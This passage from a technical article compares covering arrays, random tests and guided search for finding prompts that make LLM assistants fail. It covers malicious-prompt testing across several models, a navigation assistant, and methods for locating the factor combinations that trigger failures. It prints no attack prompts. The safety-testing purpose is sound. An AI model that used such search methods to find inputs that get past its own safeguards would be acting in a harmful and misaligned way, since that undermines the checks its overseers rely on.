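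*STELLAR* concludes that coverage brought limited benefit on malicious prompts. This is to be expected when failures are common, because almost any varied set of prompts will find plenty. The earlier comparison with random cells also found little difference when a trigger causes failures only some of the time.

The ranking changes when the score is variety. The researchers sorted the failing prompts from all the methods into groups of similar prompts, then measured the share of groups that each method reached:

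| Task and model | Search | Four-way combinations | Random choice | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts, DeepSeek-V2 16B | 79% | 89% | 89% | 56% |
| Malicious prompts, Mistral 7B | 82% | 90% | 92% | 58% |
| Malicious prompts, DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 88% | 89% | 65% |
| Malicious prompts, Qwen3 8B | 86% | 91% | 91% | 61% |
| Malicious prompts, GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 93% | 78% |
| Malicious prompts, GPT-5-chat | 98% | 96% | 96% | 93% |
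| Navigation with public data, GPT-5-chat | 96% | 88% | 87% | |
| BMW's navigation assistant, GPT-5-chat | 99% | 95% | 96% | |

For four of the six models, random choice and four-way combinations reached more groups of malicious prompts than the search did, even though the search found many more failures and so had more chances to reach each group. *STELLAR* gives these results less weight because weaker models fail easily. On GPT-5-chat, where failures were hardest to find, the search reached the most groups.

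Each group consists of similar prompts, which may fail for different reasons. For BMW's assistant, the researchers also sorted failures by the assistant's answers into nine types, such as wrong ratings and empty replies. The search found between 48% and 91% of the failures of each type, so the other methods also found some of every type, including two that an experienced tester said had not turned up in earlier testing.

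The judge's mistakes could also explain part of the search's advantage. GPT-4o mini both scored the answers during the search and decided which tests counted as failures. Its agreement with human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for malicious prompts and 0.71 for navigation. A search for low scores tends to collect prompts whose answers the judge wrongly marks down, while random tests and arrays do not select for them. A stricter check can remove many apparent failures; in *VLTest*, checking each joint test and its single-change comparisons rejected 22.5% of the joint candidates.

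Duan and colleagues also use earlier results to guide their tests. They test each change alone, then start by combining changes that the model handled correctly. They found 91 to 197 confirmed joint failures per 1,000 joint tests, 1.3 times as many as the same pairing method found with changes made by older tools. That gain came from better changes to the pictures and text, so it does not show that guided pairing is better than a covering array.

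### Predicting untested combinations

Another approach is to run the simpler combinations and predict the results of the rest. *TestifAI* tried this on five older classifiers, four for images and one for pairs of questions. In the main experiment, each input could have up to three changes, such as blur, brightness and zoom. Each change had six levels, including "none", so there were 216 possible combinations.

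The researchers ran all 91 settings with at most two changes and used the results to train a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forest predicted the classifier's accuracy at the other 125 settings. More than 90% of its estimates for the 216 settings were within ten percentage points of the true accuracy, although this includes the 91 settings it had trained on. Where all three changes were at level 3 or higher, the average prediction was off by at most 10.9 points. The researchers needed 58% fewer model runs with this method, and up to 83% fewer when they stopped testing a setting once its measured accuracy settled.

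The researchers also tried training on settings drawn at random from the whole space. For the same number of tests, starting with the settings that had the fewest changes gave better predictions for both three and four changes. This suggests that most of the loss in accuracy came from single changes and pairs. *TestifAI* warns that its predictions may be wrong when larger combinations behave differently, and recommends running some three-change tests if a team suspects this.

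For the assistant, the equivalent plan tests a baseline cell and every cell that differs from it in at most two factors, which makes 436 cells. They cover every pair of levels, which 24 well-chosen cells could also do, but only 58% of the three-way combinations. If the baseline is an English question about software with no tool, the plan never combines Spanish, medicine and the ordering system, whereas a 100-test covering array of strength 3 does.

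In return, the 436 cells make it easy to see what each change does, and they can be used to predict results for the other million or so. Those predictions are useful for comparing average accuracy across broad conditions, but with errors of up to ten points, they can't show that a particular combination fails less than 5% of the time. They also don't identify which prompts will fail.

### When to use an array and when to guide the tests

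An array is the better choice when a team has no record of past failures or needs to state what its tests rule out. The team can build the array before seeing any results, and anyone can check which combinations it includes. An array also works when a failure gives no warning, such as when the assistant fails only with three particular levels together and shows no sign of trouble with just two of them. A search can then find all three only by chance. A hundred random tests would include that combination 79% of the time, while the 100-test array always includes it.

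Guided tests are better when the team wants examples of failures quickly, or when its test budget is too small for an array strong enough to catch the failures it expects, as Wan and Wang's budget of 25 tests was. But the failure rate in guided tests, such as GPT-5-chat's 27%, doesn't estimate the rate that users will see, because the search selects prompts that seem likely to cause failures.

A team can also divide its budget. Suppose it has 600 tests for the assistant and suspects that Swahili is a weak point. The next table shows the chance of missing a three-way trigger that causes failures 10% of the time.

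| Plan for 600 tests | Trigger includes Swahili | Trigger includes another language | Trigger doesn't involve language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spread evenly | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Half spread evenly, half in Swahili | 8% | 61% | 37% |
| All in Swahili | 2% | 100% | 37% |

If all four languages are equally likely to be involved, the even plan misses the fewest triggers. Moving half the tests to Swahili is best if Swahili accounts for between about 45% and 86% of the triggers that involve a language, and testing only in Swahili is best above that.

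Moving tests to Swahili also weakens what the team can conclude if every test passes. With the even plan, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability of a typical three-way combination is 27%. If half the tests are in Swahili, the limit rises to 47% for combinations that include another language.

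## Testing in stages and finding the responsible combination

Each row for the ten-factor assistant contains 45 pairs and 120 three-way combinations, so many different combinations could have caused a failing row. The team needs to know the cause to fix the failure, and the trigger order to judge whether a higher strength is worthwhile. It can plan a larger array that identifies causes without follow-up tests, or run a small array and follow up each failure.

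If a faulty combination always causes a failure, every passing row rules out all the combinations it contains, but this rarely leaves only one suspect. The 24 rows of the smallest strength-2 array contain 1,080 pairs, counting repeats, and must cover 720 different pairs, so at least 360 pairs appear only once. When only one row fails, an average of at least 15 pairs therefore remain suspect. In the 100-row strength-3 array, an average of at least 33 three-way combinations remain suspect.

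### Arrays that identify the cause

The four-row array for language, tool and prompt length shows the problem on a small scale. If only the row 110 (Spanish, tool on, short prompt) fails, three pairs could explain it. Running all eight cells separates them:

| Trigger | Failing cells among the four | Failing cells among all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, tool on | 110 | 110, 111 |
| Spanish, short prompt | 110 | 100, 110 |
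| Tool on, short prompt | 110 | 010, 110 |

In a *locating array*, no two possible sets of d triggers make exactly the same tests fail. A *detecting array* is stricter. Whichever d combinations are the triggers, every other combination of the same size appears in at least one test that contains none of them. That test passes, which shows that the combination is not a trigger, so to find the triggers the tester only has to list the combinations that never appear in a passing test.

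The difference between locating and detecting arrays matters when there are more triggers than expected. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* gives the example of a shopping app with four factors. An ordinary strength-2 array has 12 tests, and two failing tests leave six suspect pairs. A locating array for one faulty pair has 17 tests, and a detecting array has 24. If a $50 order fails both with same-day delivery and with Mastercard, the locating array gives the same results as if $50 orders failed with domestic shipping, so the tester blames the wrong pair. The detecting array lists both faulty pairs, plus "$50 with a gift card". No test could rule out that third pair, because the app allows gift cards only with same-day delivery.

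*Optimum mixed level detecting arrays* (Shi, Tang and Yin, 2014) proves that a detecting array must include each combination of t levels in at least d + 1 tests, so an array with v levels per factor needs at least (d + 1) × v<sup>t</sup> tests. Also, d must be smaller than the number of levels of every factor. For example, if Spanish failed with each of the four topics, every Spanish test would fail, and no test could show that Spanish works with the ordering system.

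An ordinary covering array can also identify the triggers if its strength is high enough. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* proves that an array of strength t + d identifies up to d triggers with at most t levels each. We can take any combination of t levels that contains no trigger and add, for each trigger, one level that differs from the trigger's level for the same factor. The result has at most t + d levels, so some row contains it, and that row passes because it contains no trigger.

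The proof assumes that a test containing a trigger always fails and that no trigger contains another. It also requires a permitted test that contains the innocent combination but no trigger, and constraints can rule out such a test, as with the gift card. Any larger combination that contains a trigger also appears only in failing tests, so the tester should look for the smallest suspect combinations.

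The next table applies both results to the assistant.

| Triggers to identify | Strength that is enough | Smallest published array | Fewest tests any detecting array could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with up to two levels | 3 | 100 | 32 |
| Two, with up to two levels each | 4 | 508 | 48 |
| One, with up to three levels | 4 | 508 | 128 |
| Two, with up to three levels each | 5 | 2,044 | 192 |

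Locating arrays can be smaller, but they are hard to construct. With 20 three-level factors, checking that an array separates every set of two faulty pairs from every other set takes more than a trillion comparisons. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) describes a program that avoids most of these comparisons. The program builds a covering array and groups the sets by the number of rows they appear in. Sets with different counts cannot appear in exactly the same rows, so the program compares only sets with the same count, then adds rows to separate any that match. For ten three-level factors, it found an array of 72 tests that locates up to two faulty pairs. The strength-4 array that the theorem calls for would have at least 81 tests.

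Dougherty and colleagues also allow for unreliable results by requiring any two sets to differ in several tests. A difference of three tests makes it possible to correct one wrong result, and raises the number of tests from 72 to 111. One correction is far too few for rare failures. In 111 tests, a pair of three-level settings appears about 12 times, and if the pair triggers a failure with a probability (p) of 10%, about 11 of those 12 tests would pass.

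*BayesFLo* (Ji, Mak and colleagues, 2024) still assumes, in a version revised in March 2026, that a test containing a failure-causing combination always fails. It calculates how likely each suspect is to be a cause. It gives every level a small initial probability and multiplies these for combinations, so larger combinations start out less likely.

The researchers tested the method on the TCAS aircraft software, using a 19-test array of strength 2. Two tests failed, which left eight suspect pairs and 141 suspect three-way combinations. The method gave the true cause, a three-way combination, a probability of 55%, or 65% when the researchers marked two of its factors as suspicious beforehand. This combination ranked first because it was the only suspect with three or fewer levels that appeared in both failing tests. With two older methods, the tester would have checked all eight pairs first.

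The approach could be adapted to failures that occur only some of the time. If the responsible combination causes a failure with probability p each time it is tested, a passing test would multiply a suspect's odds by 1 − p instead of reducing them to zero. At p = 10%, that factor is 0.9, so clearing a suspect would take many passing tests.

### Following up a failing test

The alternative is to take the failing cell and change one factor at a time, testing again after each change. If the assistant fails on Spanish medical questions with the ordering system, changing the language removes the failure but changing the tone doesn't. If the trigger always causes a failure, ten extra tests identify the whole trigger. Together with the 24-row array, that makes 34 tests, compared with 508 for an array that can identify any single three-way trigger without follow-up tests.

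A new level can mislead the tester by introducing a different trigger, so it is best to use levels from rows that passed. The results can also mislead the tester if the failing cell contains two separate triggers, because then no single change removes the failure. If all ten changed cells still fail, the tester should change several factors together.

When the trigger causes failures only some of the time, a changed cell that passes once may still contain it. The tester has to run several fresh prompts in that cell, but can move on to the next factor as soon as one fails. The next table shows how many runs it takes to identify a three-way trigger with about a 5% chance or less of wrongly blaming any factor, assuming that nothing fails without the trigger.

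| | p = 90% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that must pass before the tester blames a factor | 3 | 51 |
| Tests if every factor gets that many | 30 | 510 |
| Average tests if the tester moves on after a failure | 17 | 223 |

If 2% of ordinary answers also fail, one failure no longer rules out a factor, and the tester has to compare failure rates. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 2% rate with similar reliability for all ten factors takes about 200 prompts per factor, or 2,000 in total. Dougherty and colleagues say that some settings, including nondeterministic ones, do not support follow-up testing of this kind. These figures suggest that it is possible but often takes many prompts.

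Comparing failures from different cells reduces the follow-up testing needed. Suppose two tests fail because of the same three-way trigger. Both contain the trigger's three levels, and each of the other seven factors has a one-in-four chance of matching, so the tests share about five levels on average. The tester then needs to follow up about five factors instead of ten. With four such failures, there is about a 10% chance that they all share any level outside the trigger. This is another reason to spread prompts over many cells, since 30 failures in one cell share all ten levels.

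### A staged plan

Follow-up is most useful as part of a plan in which each stage helps decide the next:

1. Run an array of strength 2.
2. Find the cause of each failure and record its trigger order.
3. Update the estimated shares of failures at each order.
4. If the decision rule for strength favours it, extend the tests to strength 3, either for all factors or only for those that the failures involve.
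5. Run the tests held back for random cells outside the array.

The next table gives example costs for the assistant when failures are certain and when p = 10%.

| Stage | Failures certain | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 24 | 512 |
| Follow-up for each three-way cause | 10 | about 223 |
| Extension to strength 3 | 60–100 | 1,380 |
| Random cells | 30 | 500 |

At p = 10%, the first stage runs the balanced 256-test array twice. Each pair then appears 32 times, so the tests miss a two-way trigger 3.4% of the time.

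When the team updates its estimate after the first stage, it should account for what that stage could find. The 24-row array covers every pair but only 25–37.5% of three-way combinations. If it covers a third of them, each three-way trigger it finds suggests that it missed about two more. At $5 per test, 100 more tests cost $500, so after one find the extension is worthwhile if a missed trigger costs more than $250. Before the find, the threshold was about $860 to $1,100. One find is weak evidence, so the team should combine it with its earlier estimate. Finding none is also weak evidence, because if three such triggers existed, the 24 tests would miss all of them about 30% of the time.

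Reusing the first stage's rows saves tests because adding rows never removes coverage. A strength-3 array for the assistant has at least 84 rows, so a team that keeps its 24 rows needs at least 60 more. It needs at most 100 more, because it can always run the best published array in full. How close it gets to 60 depends on whether the 24 rows fit into a compact strength-3 array.

With balanced arrays, all the first-stage tests can be reused. The 512 tests are two of the seven copies of the 256-test array in the earlier 1,892-test plan, so 1,380 tests remain.

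A team can also build the larger array first and run it in parts. The method behind the 256-test array can handle 17 factors, so the team can add an eleventh column that does not correspond to a real factor and use its four levels to split the tests into four blocks of 64. For any two of the ten real factors, the whole array contains each pair of values with each level of the eleventh column exactly four times, so each block contains each pair exactly four times. The team can run one block, study the failures, and then run the other three to complete strength 3.

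The random cells guard against mistakes in the plan because they may reveal triggers with more levels than the team expected. The team should choose these cells in advance and leave them out of the search for causes. If 500 random cells all pass, the team can be 95% confident that the assistant's overall failure rate is below about 0.6% for users whose prompts have the same mix of levels as those cells.

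### When one failure hides another

A test with two triggers still produces only one failure, so the tester may stop looking after finding the first cause. Suppose the assistant fails on every Spanish prompt, and about six of the array's 24 rows are in Spanish. If the pairs that appear only once are spread evenly over the rows, at least 72 of the 576 pairs that do not involve language appear only in those six rows. If a hostile tone with a spreadsheet is one of those 72 pairs and also causes a failure, the array's results will not show this second cause separately.

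The tester can uncover the hidden pairs by fixing the first cause and rerunning the six rows with fresh prompts. If a fix will take time, the tester can rerun the six rows in other languages and keep everything else the same, so that all the hidden pairs are tested without interference from Spanish. These reruns take far less work than a new array. The team should do them before it updates the shares of trigger orders, because otherwise it will count the easy failures and miss the ones they hide.

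Recording how each test failed also helps. If an assistant fills a tool's fields in the wrong language when given Spanish prompts, and also gives a wrong dose for one of those prompts, there are probably two causes. Ji and colleagues assume only one type of failure, arguing that earlier testing has usually removed most faults. That assumption is less reasonable for an assistant whose answers can go wrong in many ways at once.

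A passing test can also hide a failure. If the assistant declines a medical question, it never calls the ordering system, so the test cannot reveal a fault in the call. The array still lists "medicine, with the ordering system" as covered. The tester should record that combination as uncovered and write a prompt that the assistant will act on.

### Clean results after earlier failures

If a faulty combination always causes a failure, and every row passes on the final version of the assistant, then the rows rule out every combination they contain, no matter how the team chose its tests.

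Uncertain failures need more care, but only after a test fails. If every test passes, there are no failures to react to, so a staged plan runs the same tests as a fixed one and the usual limits on p apply.

Changing the assistant and retesting until a round is clean gives a trigger more chances to go undetected. Suppose each round exposes every pair 29 times, and none of the changes affects a particular trigger with p = 10%. That trigger has a 4.7% chance of going undetected in any one round and a 21% chance of going undetected in at least one of five. A team that reports only the last round should also report how many rounds came before it.

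A change that fixes one failure can cause another, so earlier passes may also no longer apply. If a team runs 3,000 balanced tests but only the last 500 use the final version, each pair has about 31 relevant exposures instead of 188, and the 95% upper limit on p for a pair rises from 1.6% to about 9%. For the same reason, the random cells are most useful after the last change. The team also needs new prompts for its final round, since rerunning the prompts that led to a fix mainly checks whether the fix handles those prompts.

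### Which tests to run first

The order of the tests matters if a run may end early. Programs may list rows in sorted order, with all the English tests first. If a run of the 100-test array stops halfway through that order, it may include no Hindi or Swahili tests and so miss 72 pairs and 1,152 three-way combinations that involve those languages.

Qin, Cui and colleagues describe a way to score a test order. They count the combinations covered so far after each test, plot the counts as a curve, and measure the area under it. Test orders that cover more combinations early have a larger area.

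The five tests for English and Spanish speakers under the earlier constraint give a small example. In the order printed there, they cover a running total of 3, 5, 8, 10 and 11 pairs. Moving the long Spanish prompt without the tool to second place raises the second total from 5 to 6 and leaves the others unchanged. The first two tests then include both languages and both tool settings, whereas the printed order begins with two English tests.

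Their experiment tested how well coverage and other measures, calculated without running the program, predict the share of planted faults that a set of tests detects. It used 32 test scenarios from eight open-source projects. The planted faults included 285 in the text-search program grep and 9 in BusyBox, a collection of Unix tools.

Coverage was a valid predictor, but measures of how the tests are distributed, such as how much they differ from one another, generally took less computing time. The best measure also depended on the test set's properties. The study compared whole test sets, not different orders of the same set, so it supports ordering tests by coverage only indirectly. The programs tested were also conventional software.

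For the assistant, a simple approach is to start with four tests that together include all 40 levels, if the array contains four such rows, and then keep picking the test that adds the most new pairs. Once all pairs are covered, the tester can do the same for three-way combinations. Qin, Cui and colleagues also describe a score that combines single levels, pairs and three-way combinations, with weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. These weights roughly follow the shares of failures in conventional software, so a team with its own failure record should use the shares from that record instead. Teams with results from other models can also use a test order learned from those results.

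Coverage is a poor guide to which test to run next when every pair has already appeared many times, as in the plan for p = 10%. It is then better to run the tests in complete blocks of 64, because the counts stay balanced if the run stops between blocks. Within each block, the tests should run in random order. If the company updates the assistant during the run, a random order makes it unlikely that all the Swahili tests come after the update. If they did, a change in the model could look like an effect of language.
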